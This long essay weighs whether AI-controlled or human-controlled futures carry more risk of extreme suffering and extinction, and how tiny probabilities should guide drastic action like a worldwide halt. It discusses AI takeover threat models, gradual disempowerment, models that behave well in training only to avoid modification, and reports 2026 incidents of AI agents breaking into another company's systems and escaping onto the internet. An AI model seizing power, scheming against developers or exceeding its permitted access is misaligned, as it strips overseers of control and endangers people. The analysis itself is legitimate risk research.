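
The first guess about human control makes human-controlled outcomes about as urgent as AI-controlled ones, and the second makes them about a tenth as urgent. The guesses differ only in whether 1 in 50 or 1 in 500 human-controlled futures would be a worst case, and nobody has evidence that could show which is more accurate.

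Even if AI-controlled and human-controlled futures would contain equal suffering on average, one could be more urgent because it is more likely. If AI takeover had a 10 percent chance and human control a 90 percent chance, human-controlled futures would account for nine times as much expected suffering.

If superintelligence arrives, lowering the chance of AI control raises the chance of human control by the same amount. If both kinds of future contain the same suffering on average, this shift doesn't reduce the expected suffering. People worried about suffering would then do better to improve both kinds of future. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on an online forum, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished making human-controlled futures more likely from making them better, and said people could also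 try to make AI-controlled futures better. He thinks hardly anyone cares about this last task, for example about whether a misaligned AI that kills everyone goes on to produce a somewhat better future than it otherwise would.

### A near-even estimate

The only number Vinding cites is Tomasik's 52 percent in favour of human control. It comes from a long list of beliefs on Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, where he warns that most of the figures are quick intuitive guesses about somewhat vague propositions. Numbers this close to 50 percent mostly reflect how hard the questions are. Tomasik also gives 52 percent to the idea that electing more liberal politicians reduces suffering in the far future, and 50 percent to the idea that climate change will cause more suffering than it prevents.

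Tomasik isn't optimistic about humans either. In the same list, he gives a 72 percent chance that human-inspired colonisation of space, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. He is comparing only amounts of suffering, so he doesn't count any happiness in a human-controlled future.

Tomasik gives his reasons in a separate essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He assigns made-up scores to the suffering that might result from a typical rogue AI and from a human-inspired one. He doesn't add up the scores, so the totals here are simple sums.

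| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers and other programs that can suffer** | −20 | −30 |
| **Experiments and scientific simulations** | −80 | −60 |
| **Strange or extreme projects** | −10 | – |
| **Wild nature, preserved or simulated** | – | −3.2 |
| **Simulations people value for their own sake, such as violent games** | – | −100 |
| **Sadists with computing power** | – | −15 |
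| **Unforeseen ways to enlarge or prolong the universe** | −100 | −70 |
| **Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering** | – | +50 |
| **Total** | −210 | −228.2 |

Human empathy would reduce the risk of suffering in some cases. People might insist on gentler experiments, as they sometimes do with laboratory animals today. But human values are also more complicated than the goal of making paperclips, the standard example of a pointless aim that an AI might pursue. A paperclip needs no further attention once it is made, whereas people would want art, games and company forever, and providing these might take a great many thinking subsystems that could themselves suffer.

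The totals point slightly the other way from the 52 percent, so neither should be relied on much. If the simulations that people value scored −50 instead of −100, the human-inspired AI's total would improve to −178.2 and rogue AI would look worse. Leaving out both rows about unforeseen possibilities gives totals of −110 for the rogue AI and −208.2 for the human-inspired one. Tomasik says the analysis has "huge error bars".

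The risk of extreme suffering under AI control depends largely on whether many conscious minds would exist. Tomasik quotes Schneider's suggestion that a superintelligence might lack consciousness, because humans seem to need it mainly for unfamiliar tasks and few tasks would be unfamiliar to such a system. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill put the chance of many conscious AIs after an AI takeover at 80 percent or more. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium, expected a single system that was neither sentient nor conscious. If Colbourn is right, the world after a takeover might contain very little suffering, unless the AI created conscious minds for some purpose. He still has strong reason to fear a takeover as a cause of extinction, but less reason than MacAskill to fear it as an s-risk.

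Tomasik wrote parts of the essay in 2014, when people often imagined a rogue AI with an arbitrary goal. Developers now train AI on human writing and try to give it human values, so an AI that escapes control may well care about people in some distorted way. Tomasik thinks the risk of such a near miss may be highest where safety work has brought an AI's goals close to human values but hasn't kept humans in charge, who could notice the mistake and correct it. Here, human control has a clear advantage over an AI that nearly shares our values.

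### The kinds of people and AIs that would seize power

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for the group Forethought, compares a takeover by AI with one by a person or small group using AI. Davidson leans towards thinking that the AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares a typical AI with a person picked at random, and he expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. He reasons that evolution favoured humans who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and that people still often gain from selfishness during their lives. Developers, by contrast, mostly reward AI models for seeming helpful, harmless and honest. They can also watch a model's behaviour, and even some of its thinking, much more closely than society can watch a person.

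But neither a random person nor a random AI would take over the world, so he argues that we should compare the humans and the AIs that would actually do it. Because we know much less about what future AIs will value, their values may vary more widely than human values do, and this can reverse the result.

Suppose we score moral character on a scale where the average human gets 0 and the average AI gets 1. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for humans and 2 for AIs, and any human or AI that scores below −2 seizes power given the chance. The humans who seize power then average about −2.4, and the AIs that do so average about −2.9. So the AIs that seize power are worse than the humans who do, even though the average AI is better than the average human. A larger share of AIs would also seize power, about 6.7 percent compared with 2.3 percent of humans.

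Davidson doubts, however, that a cut-off for bad values determines who seizes power. Whether somebody does so depends more on how strongly they respect rules, property and other people's freedom than on what they want for the world. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, but they might still have succeeded in making it kind. He also expects AI to care about things humans can recognise, because both learn many of the same broad concepts from the world.

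Davidson thinks the people most willing to take over are likely to be self-obsessed and to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Some might behave better once they were secure and extremely rich, since they would have less to gain by mistreating anyone. But humans are more likely than AIs to want revenge or to enjoy cruelty, and he links those motives directly to s-risks. He also expects humans to make more mistakes with threats and commitments, although a ruler could avoid this by following an AI's advice.

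*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* drew a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality. One commenter thought that the text, read carefully, made human takeover look better than AI takeover in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. Others argued that the answer depends entirely on how hard alignment is. They thought an AI that takes over would probably be fairly nice if alignment is easy, but that if it is hard, companies will have raced ahead and built an AI with more or less random goals.

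A takeover would be evidence that alignment was hard. Suppose alignment is initially as likely to be easy as hard, and AI would take over in 5 percent of the easy cases and 50 percent of the hard ones. After a takeover, the chance that alignment was hard is 0.25 ÷ 0.275, or about 91 percent. The friendly AIs in the easy cases improve the average outcome of a takeover very little because they rarely take over. This is a serious problem for Davidson's conclusion, but less so for his point about cruelty, because an AI with random goals would not particularly aim to hurt anyone.

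### Whether today's AI models are kind

In January 2025, Davidson described the AI models of the time as humble, cooperative and kind. Their training had focused on pleasant and helpful conversation. He warned that later training would consist largely of automated tasks, such as writing software, with automated rewards. That would encourage traits like efficiency and a dislike of falling behind schedule, and might leave little room for kindness.

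Events in 2026 give that warning more weight. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face break-in and September's escape onto the internet were carrying out tasks on their own, which is a better guide to how a powerful AI would behave than polite conversation is. Their behaviour is evidence that they were willing to break rules, the trait Davidson thinks matters most to whether a system seizes power. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI in charge of the world would want anyone to suffer, because a system that breaks rules to finish a task may be dangerous without being cruel.

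Several people in the LessWrong discussion rejected the claim about kindness. They argued that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any goal would behave well in training, because good behaviour earns rewards and bad behaviour would lead developers to change the AI. If so, its good behaviour would not be evidence of its aims. Another commenter said that a chatbot's pleasant personality is a character the underlying model plays, and that the model can play a villain just as easily with different instructions.

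A defender replied that if a model plays one role in every relevant situation, there is no practical difference between the role and its real character. That is reasonable for situations like those in which people have observed the model, but no model has ever ruled the world, and its behaviour in ordinary work might not carry over. Tests of generosity have a related weakness. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* guessed that Anthropic's Claude was probably more altruistic than the median Western person in simulated scenarios, but noted that Claude had nothing to gain or lose in them.

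The 2026 incidents fit better with models that picked up a mix of good and bad habits from different parts of their training than with either side's view in this dispute. A reliably cooperative model would not have broken into another company's computers, and a model carefully hiding its aims would have tried harder not to get caught.

If so, developers can still change the mixture. Davidson suggests training a software-writing AI inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and customers and evaluators sometimes check how decently it behaved while it worked. This might make a takeover less likely, and less terrible if it happened.

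### Fanatics, sadists and coups

Vinding's human-controlled category is much wider than a takeover by one person. It also includes an elected government that uses AI badly, and a world of many competing companies and states with no single ruler. One participant in the LessWrong discussion wasn't confident that the outcome would be good even if the U.S. government controlled the world and used AI to enforce that control. Davidson's argument about dark triad traits doesn't apply to ordinary voters, so it cannot show that the average human-controlled future would be worse than the average AI-controlled one.

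Ordinary people can still support terrible things if they believe in them. Malevolent people want others to suffer or don't care whether they do, while ideological fanatics will accept almost any suffering because they are so sure of their cause. Most fanatics aren't sadists, and they can recruit far more followers than a sadist can. One LessWrong commenter's list of motives for hurting people includes religious dogma, justice, deterrence and tradition, all of which can seem respectable to the person acting on them. The commenter thought AI would probably lack these motives unless humans instilled them.

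Competition between beliefs could favour intolerant ones. In his own symposium, Tremlett wondered whether the ideologies that spread most successfully are those that forbid their followers to hold any other and require them to convert everyone else. People with tolerant beliefs can live alongside such an ideology for a while, but its followers won't tolerate theirs. If the whole world came to agree on its values, those values might therefore be closed and extreme. Tremlett presented this as a vague worry, and other participants were more hopeful. Michael St Jules expected people to come to agree that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when preventing it requires little sacrifice, unless something locked their values in first. Another participant thought attitudes to animals would change a good deal once hardly anyone ate them.

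Advanced AI could remove one of the main obstacles to a cruel ruler, the need for other people's help. A coup today requires soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the state running and many others to stay quiet. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems loyal to one person would not refuse such orders. The plotters might not even need systems that were openly theirs, since whoever trained a country's military AI could make it secretly loyal to them.

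The danger of a coup may also arrive before that of an AI takeover. A president or general already has an army and a budget, so they could seize power with less capable AI than a takeover by a rogue system would require, since that system would start with almost nothing. But the gap might be short. An AI able to replace the staff of a great power could probably do AI research too, and unless the new rulers stopped development, they might lose control of it within months, so that the coup led to AI control.

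Who would end up in charge depends partly on security. One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI company that avoids using its most capable models for research because of the danger, but fails to protect the files that contain them. Whoever stole a model would have to be able and willing to break into a large company or a government, and the commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people controlling superintelligence would probably be a better sample of humanity, while any AI that took over would still have chosen to scheme against humans.

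MacAskill thinks the future is quite a bit more likely to be locked in this century than humanity is to go extinct, partly because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely and keep rulers alive. In the same debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. If MacAskill is right, this century may be the last chance to prevent the worst cases under human control. But a locked-in future need not be cruel, and either humans or AI systems could impose it.

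### The argument from superior power

One objection to parity is that superintelligence would be far more powerful than humans, so it could cause suffering on a far larger scale. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that no human can dominate humanity without the cooperation of many others, whereas an AI's power has no such biological limit. AI would therefore be more likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, even if it were better behaved on average. Another commenter thought Stalin would be preferable to a paperclip-making AI because Stalin had to sleep, wanted people's approval and would eventually die.

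Most of this difference comes from comparing a superintelligent AI with a person who has no superintelligence, and it disappears if the person commands one too. A reply to the Stalin comment pointed out that such a ruler might not need sleep in any way that mattered, might become immortal and would have superhuman protection from assassins. A human-controlled future with advanced AI would also contain the same machines, which could build the same prisons or simulations.

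People may be able to control only AI systems weaker than those that would escape their control. If so, a careful ruler would have to do without the most powerful AI, and human-controlled futures would on average involve less capable technology. But competition would push rulers toward more powerful AI, since a ruler who held back might lose to one who didn't.

The risk from human control also depends on the ruler's ambitions. One commenter argued that a dictator's worst wishes usually concern the people nearby, and that few power-hungry people have strong preferences about distant galaxies. Much of the universe might then be pleasant under human rule, even if life near the dictator was terrible. Someone else replied that many people hold strong and sometimes ugly views about how all societies should live. A ruler who simply wanted to live as long as possible might also send out machines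 to seize every star for its energy, leaving no distant places where people could live freely. That would prevent both happy and miserable lives there. The suffering would instead come from rulers who wanted their doctrine to govern everyone, or who needed workers that could suffer.

Great power also lets its holder relieve more suffering, so its effect depends on what the holder wants. The objection is therefore a good reason to fear superintelligence whoever controls it, but only a modest reason to think AI control would cause more suffering than human control.

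### Extinction is less evenly balanced

The case against treating AI control and human control as equally risky is much stronger for extinction. The LessWrong critics observed that hardly any competent person wants everyone to die, whereas many goals an AI might have would lead it to kill everyone as a side effect. Even a cruel ruler usually wants something from other people, such as love or fear, and would have to keep some of them alive to get it.

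One participant in that discussion answered that no human has ever had enough power to do without everyone else. In this participant's view, Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed it, and might have killed more than 95 percent of people if he could have replaced them with machines he preferred. The participant added that AI companions could be funnier, braver and more attractive than humans, so a dictator might not miss human company. A critic responded that even a tiny surviving population would preserve the chance of a better future, and guessed that most people want affection from other humans too deeply to accept a substitute.

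Humans could also cause extinction without intending to. Mogensen suggested in Tremlett's symposium that an engineered pandemic might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to disappear completely, because an AI that killed everyone would remain. He doubted that another species would evolve a technological culture. MacAskill put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth reaches a point of no return this century at perhaps 1 to 5 percent.

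These points suggest that human extinction is considerably more likely under AI control than under human control. The two could still be equally urgent, because human control may be more likely to happen. If human control had a 90 percent chance and AI control 10 percent, extinction would have to be nine times as likely under AI control for the two to contribute equally to the total extinction risk. But someone who thinks AI takeover is likely and mainly wants to prevent extinction has little reason to accept the parity claim.

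### Where human and AI control run together

Many futures would mix human and AI control, although the comparison assumes that each is clearly one or the other. A human who took over the world with AI would use it to watch, decide and act. If an AI took over, it would have been designed and trained by humans, and would probably have started out inside a human organisation. One LessWrong commenter wondered what an emperor connected to AI through a brain implant would come to want, and whether that would still be a human ambition.

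Humans could also lose control without anybody seizing it, a process often called gradual disempowerment. Tomasik expected something like this. In his account, AI systems become useful trading partners, then drive humans out of business by being more productive, and finally gain political influence until they run the world. He compares them to corporations, which people created but which can pursue profit in ways few of their employees would choose.

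Humans could lose control to AI gradually, without any single day that looks like a takeover. Suppose officials accept an AI's advice 60 percent of the time in one year and 99 percent ten years later, because it is usually right. They could still refuse the advice, but they might no longer have the knowledge or staff to act without it. Human control would then be a matter of degree. Any resulting suffering could come from what people wanted, from the AI's tendencies, or from competition that rewarded those who cared least about the suffering.

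*The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) divides the risks of AI-driven suffering into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI that faithfully follows flawed human values. The last is another mixed case, and Leighton and Veldran consider it almost entirely overlooked. Such an AI might expand factory farming, or spread wild animals to other planets, because the people who trained it saw nothing wrong with either.

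This outcome is AI-controlled by the usual definition, since no human can overrule the system, but its cruelty comes from humans. Better technical alignment would not prevent it, because the AI is already aligned with its makers. Keeping the AI under human control might change little if the people in control wanted cheap meat, though it would still allow them to change their minds. If people had built such an AI in 1700 and given it the values then common in Europe, it might still be protecting slavery today.

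Several of Leighton and Veldran's examples appear under more than one heading. Factory farming and suffering AI systems can both result from human misuse or from flawed values that an AI has adopted, and either humans or a misaligned AI might punish people to make them obey. Leighton and Veldran want developers to assess how their systems affect suffering and to give its prevention more priority. Because the risks overlap, both measures could help whether humans or AI ended up in control. They also want humans to keep responsible control, so they don't treat flawed human values as a reason to let AI rule.

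### How much of parity is ignorance

At least for suffering, the evidence supports a claim of parity much better if parity means that nobody can tell which danger is larger than if it means that the two are about equally large. Tomasik's scores are made up, Davidson's conclusion is tentative, and the arguments about character depend on AI systems that don't exist yet.

Not knowing whether AI control or human control is worse doesn't make them equally bad, however. Suppose a person gives a 52 percent chance that human control would cause 10 units less suffering than AI control, and a 48 percent chance that it would cause 1,000 units more. On average, human control is then worse by about 475 units. If the 10 and the 1,000 are swapped, human control is better by about 515 units. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so comparing the two kinds of control also requires some idea of how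 bad each possibility would be.

Human control has the advantage that people can notice a mistake and reverse it, unless they have built a regime that nobody can remove. But human cruelty and fanaticism are among the few causes of extreme suffering with a long historical record, while the claim that AI would share them rests mostly on speculation about training. It is therefore reasonable to take both dangers seriously, but they may not be equally urgent, because urgency also depends on how likely each kind of control is and how much people can do about it.

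Someone who rates the two dangers equal out of ignorance, rather than because they have measured them, has a strong reason to study the comparison further, since a better answer could change where they put their effort. Tomasik made this point about his own scores, which he thought were relevant to whether people who care mainly about suffering should work on AI risk at all. Some work is worth doing whichever danger is worse. Protecting AI models from theft, for example, makes it harder for a would-be dictator to get hold of one and for a rogue system to copy itself out of the company that built it.

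## How far extreme stakes can justify drastic action

A worldwide pause would require much greater sacrifices than guarding AI models against theft, and a permanent ban would require even more. When everyone's life is at stake, even a small chance of disaster can sometimes justify a large sacrifice, as supporters often argue. But philosophers have found that the same reasoning, applied consistently, can justify almost anything.

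### From severity to a reason to act

Suppose a city faces a 10 percent chance of a loss of 10 and a 0.1 percent chance of a loss of 10,000. The expected losses are 1 and 10. A planner who goes by expected value should therefore spend up to ten times as much to remove the second danger, even though it will almost certainly not happen. Airlines reason in roughly this way when they put more effort into preventing crashes than lost luggage.

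The rule sets no minimum probability. A one in a trillion chance of disaster outweighs a certain loss if the disaster would be more than a trillion times as bad. Whoever describes the largest catastrophe can therefore override every other concern, however weak their evidence.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents this problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man will keep his promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and Pascal concedes a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that he has them and would keep any promise. Pascal values the money in his wallet at one happy day. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy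 days, which is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's first refusal was sensible, since a bigger promise deserves less belief. His mistake, if he made one, was agreeing to a single probability for every possible promise before hearing the offer. But even someone more careful will always find a large enough promise worth accepting, unless the probability they assign falls at least as fast as the reward grows. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky's original version involved a threat to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to the arguments people make about AI.

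### What it takes to refuse the mugger

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that anyone who dismisses the mugger must also refuse some trade that looks good. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and its owner dies that night.

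There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept a reckless theory, on which every swap in the series is worth making, and so it is worth giving up something certain for a minuscule chance of something vast. The second is to accept a timid theory, on which at least one swap is not worth making, which means that at some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a tiny extra risk. The third is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

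Beckstead and Thomas note that the same puzzle arises for suffering. Suppose a sequence of gambles begins with one certain year of agony, and each step makes the agony ten times longer but 0.1 percent less likely. If every step makes things worse, the last gamble is worse than the first, and people should accept a certain year of agony to avoid a risk that will almost certainly never materialise. One way to avoid this conclusion is to say that beyond some point, more years add almost nothing. That is easier to believe about happy years than about agony, because the ten-thousandth year of torture doesn't seem less bad than the first. Beckstead and Thomas therefore find timidity especially hard to defend for suffering, which is a problem for anyone who wants to dismiss remote s-risks.

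They also have an argument against timidity that doesn't involve magic. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Someone then changes the rescue equipment so that it would save 10,000, but with a 1 percent chance of failing and saving only 999. This is plainly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the number saved by ten if the equipment works and reduces it by one if it fails, while the failure rate stays at 1 percent. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, but the equipment would save nobody if it failed. A timid theory can imply that the original raffle was at least as good as this one, even though each change looked like a clear gain.

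*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion that we should prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a modest certain good. Wilkinson calls this "fanaticism", a technical term unrelated to political fanaticism. His example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one life with malaria nets or fund research that would almost certainly fail but might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks rejecting fanaticism has even stranger results than accepting it. For instance, the ranking of two policies today could depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which neither policy can affect.

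Wilkinson also gives reasons to distrust the feeling that fanaticism is absurd. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when a fingerprint match had a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. People who misjudge a 1 percent chance may still be right to ignore a chance of one in a quadrillion, so these findings don't vindicate the mugger. They matter more for AI, where many people may be treating a 1 percent chance of extinction as zero.

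### Ignoring very small probabilities

The obvious remedy, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714, is to treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as impossible. This justifies refusing Pascal's mugger, but somebody has to choose the cut-off, and one in a million seems no less arbitrary than one in a billion.

A worse difficulty with ignoring outcomes below a probability cut-off is that the result can depend on how finely people divide the outcomes. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, and an analyst divides it into 1,000 scenarios, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, the analyst would ignore every scenario and conclude that there was no danger.

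Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. People rank possible outcomes from worst to best and set aside the extremes at both ends, using them at most to break ties. With a cut-off of 1 percent, a bad outcome counts as extreme if the chance of something at least that bad is below 1 percent. Dividing the catastrophe into narrower scenarios no longer causes it to be ignored. But the method is still timid, so it has the same problems with the raffle, and it would make a 0.9 percent chance of the worst possible future almost irrelevant.

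The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends ignoring tiny probabilities on practical grounds. People have limited time and can't calculate with unlimited precision, so they must be free to treat a probability very close to zero as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same leniency should apply to the cut-off itself. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they should also be able to ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything. This is a good reply to Smith's argument, though a person could still use a fixed cut-off as a rough working rule without believing that the exact number has any deeper justification.

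### Whether AI risk is a case of tiny probabilities

Most published estimates of the danger from AI are far above any plausible cut-off. In his September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Surveyed Americans and MacAskill gave estimates of a few percent over a century, but for different disasters, so averaging these figures would be misleading.

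Christiano sounded more alarmed by November. In a Toronto lecture, published with an introduction in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would run the world in pursuit of their own goals, and that the president of the United States could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the U.S. military. He put the odds at something like a coin flip if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect them to go that fast, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic government responses.

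He also said that any figure is somebody's opinion, because no quantitative model or comparable past event could provide one. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had raised his probability of continued acceleration in AI progress from 50 percent to about two thirds in two months, though he stressed that the data were weak. Infobae also relays Gizmodo's point that some AI safety groups raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider nothing else.

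An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Christiano made the weaker claim that many people would be reasonably likely to die during or soon after one. If his 15 percent estimate for a takeover within three years is right, and one takeover in ten would cause extinction, the chance of extinction from a takeover in that period is 1.5 percent. That chance would have to be thousands of times smaller before it began to resemble the mugger's offer.

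Evidence about today's models is more reassuring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. A heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR based its best guess mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities. It had much less confidence in the company's safeguards or alignment training, and thought the evidence was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment.

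AI risk that is low today may not stay low. METR found in November that development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so someone can consistently believe that current models pose little danger and that models three years from now will pose a great deal.

The probability of the worst s-risks is much harder to judge. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* gives four reasons for thinking that s-risks as a group are too likely to ignore. First, s-risks could come about in many separate ways, and the probabilities add up. Second, they would also come from causes that already produce mass suffering, such as cruelty, indifference and nature. Third, new technology creates new ways to harm, as nuclear weapons did. Fourth, a civilisation spread across space would contain many more potential victims.

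The second reason is the strongest because it most clearly separates s-risks from the mugger's magic. The fourth is mostly about how much suffering there would be, although a larger population also gives a rare cruelty more chances to occur. Together, the reasons make a good case for taking s-risks seriously as a group. They don't show that the most extreme s-risks are likely enough to matter, so anyone whose calculation depends on those cases may still be relying on a tiny probability.

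Even if a catastrophe is likely, one person's chance of preventing it may be tiny. The EA Forum article compares this with voting, which hardly anyone considers foolish merely because a single ballot is so unlikely to decide an election. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, however, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint on the grounds that everyday actions have an infinitesimal chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Few people would feel obliged to buy the drink, even though the argument relies on fairly plausible facts.

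Small individual contributions, like votes, can add up to a large and predictable effect. Suppose ten million people can each lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. Anyone who ignores probabilities below one in a million will do nothing, and if they all reason that way, humanity loses the chance to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. It therefore makes more sense to apply a cut-off to the joint effort than to each person's share, and the effort to reduce extinction risk is well above it. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* defends the broader conclusion that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still give priority to the far future.

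### Preparing for the worst case

If nobody trusts the probabilities, people might try to decide without them. One way is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It seems to favour a halt, since building superintelligence might kill everyone. But a worldwide halt could also have terrible outcomes.

| | If it goes well | If it goes as badly as possible |
|---|---|---|
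| **Build AI quickly** | Cures and great wealth, worth 100 | A misaligned AI kills everyone, −1,000 |
| **Enforce a worldwide halt** | Slower but safer progress, worth 20 | A war over enforcement kills everyone, −1,000 |

If building AI could cause human extinction, and so could a war over enforcing a halt, the two options are equal under maximin, which compares only worst outcomes. This holds even if the probability of extinction is 20 percent from AI and one in a million from war. Maximin favors the halt if the war would leave a few survivors, but it favors building AI if the enforcers might set up a permanent regime that tortures its subjects. The ranking can change whenever someone thinks of a worse possibility. A temporary pause doesn't improve the worst case, because AI development resumes afterwards and could still cause extinction.

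In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on conditions from John Rawls to propose when this kind of caution is reasonable. It is reasonable when people can't reliably estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable possible outcomes if they choose an alternative. Gardiner added that they should consider only realistic outcomes, so that no one can win an argument just by imagining a worse catastrophe.

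AI fits these conditions only in part. Christiano's remarks support the first, though even a rough guess is enough to tell a 15 percent risk from one in a quadrillion. The second is more doubtful. A healthy 30-year-old may be content to wait for AI's benefits, but someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has a lot to gain. Building superintelligence easily meets the third condition, but that is a reason to choose the halt only if people can accept the halt's own worst realistic result.

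The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning a drug, for example, may save some patients from side effects and leave others to die of the disease. Sunstein does accept maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, in special cases where people can't assign probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, and removing it would not require too great a sacrifice or create comparable dangers.

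On this view, precaution supports measures that sacrifice little and have mild worst cases. One is preparing to stop, which Wiblin's introduction describes as part of Christiano's plan. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance needed to slow down sharply later. A government that built the capacity to inspect data centers and halt training runs would have lost relatively little if the danger turned out to be imaginary, provided it didn't abuse those powers. Precaution gives much less support to a ban enforceable only by threatening war.

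### Beckers's argument from possibility

The philosopher Beckers (2017) argues in *AAAI* that the mere possibility of extreme suffering is reason enough not to build AI. He thinks people who worry that AI might cause terrible suffering to humans should worry at least as much about humans causing it to an AI. He isn't convinced that superhuman capacities make sense, and addresses his argument to researchers who take them seriously.

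His argument begins with supersuffering, his term for suffering by one being that exceeds the combined suffering of every human alive today. If an AI could far surpass humans in intelligence, he sees no reason to rule out that it could also far surpass them in its capacity to suffer. Supersuffering might happen by accident. An engineer testing how an AI responds to pain could run a million simulations in a fraction of a second, and a bug could set the pain a thousand times too high. An AI that felt empathy by reproducing any suffering it observed might relive the suffering of all recorded history.

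Beckers then considers three reasons for going ahead anyway. One is that the benefits to humans would be worth the risk. He replies that supersuffering is so bad that even a small probability of it outweighs those benefits, especially since AI might also destroy or enslave humanity. Another is that an AI might instead experience equally extreme pleasure. He answers that causing suffering deserves more blame than causing the same amount of pleasure deserves praise. For example, most people think it would be wrong to press a button with a 50 percent chance of breaking a stranger's leg and a 50 percent chance of healing someone else's.

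The third reason, which Beckers grants, is that anything people do might eventually lead to extreme suffering. A cure for cancer might save the life of a future dictator, but any alternative might also lead to extreme suffering, and he thinks people can't be responsible for a danger that exists whatever they do. With AI, however, people can make certain that no AI ever suffers by never building one, so he concludes that humanity should not try to build one.

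Beckers's reply about benefits relies on an assumption he doesn't establish. By his own definition, supersuffering could be only slightly worse than everyone's present suffering combined. If we count that as 8 billion units, or 1 per person, a 1 percent chance of it is an expected loss of 80 million units. If AI gave each person a benefit worth 0.1 units, the total would be 800 million, ten times as much. Beckers can reply that copies of the AI would multiply the suffering, or that the danger to humans cancels the benefits, but then his conclusion depends on how likely and how large these effects are, not only on whether they are possible.

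It is also unclear what else the argument would forbid. It would rule out settling Mars if the settlers' descendants might one day suffer enormously, since nobody will suffer there if nobody goes. The same goes for breeding a new kind of farm animal. Having children is the most obvious case, since a generation that had none could be certain that no later human would suffer. In a later, fuller version of the paper, Beckers excludes that option by stipulating that any strategy certain to cause human extinction is unacceptable, but he doesn't argue for the stipulation.

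The stipulation allows parenthood but still rules out the Mars settlement. Beckers reaches his conclusion by asking whether people can be certain of preventing suffering in AIs in particular. If he asked whether they can be certain of preventing extreme suffering in anyone, the answer would be no with or without AI, and AI would no longer be a special case. It is still reasonable to worry about creating a new class of beings who might suffer in ways nobody notices. The later version fits this worry better because it concludes more narrowly that conscious AI should be banned, and people could lift the ban if they found a method certain to prevent supersuffering. Even that test is demanding, since hardly anything in engineering is certain.

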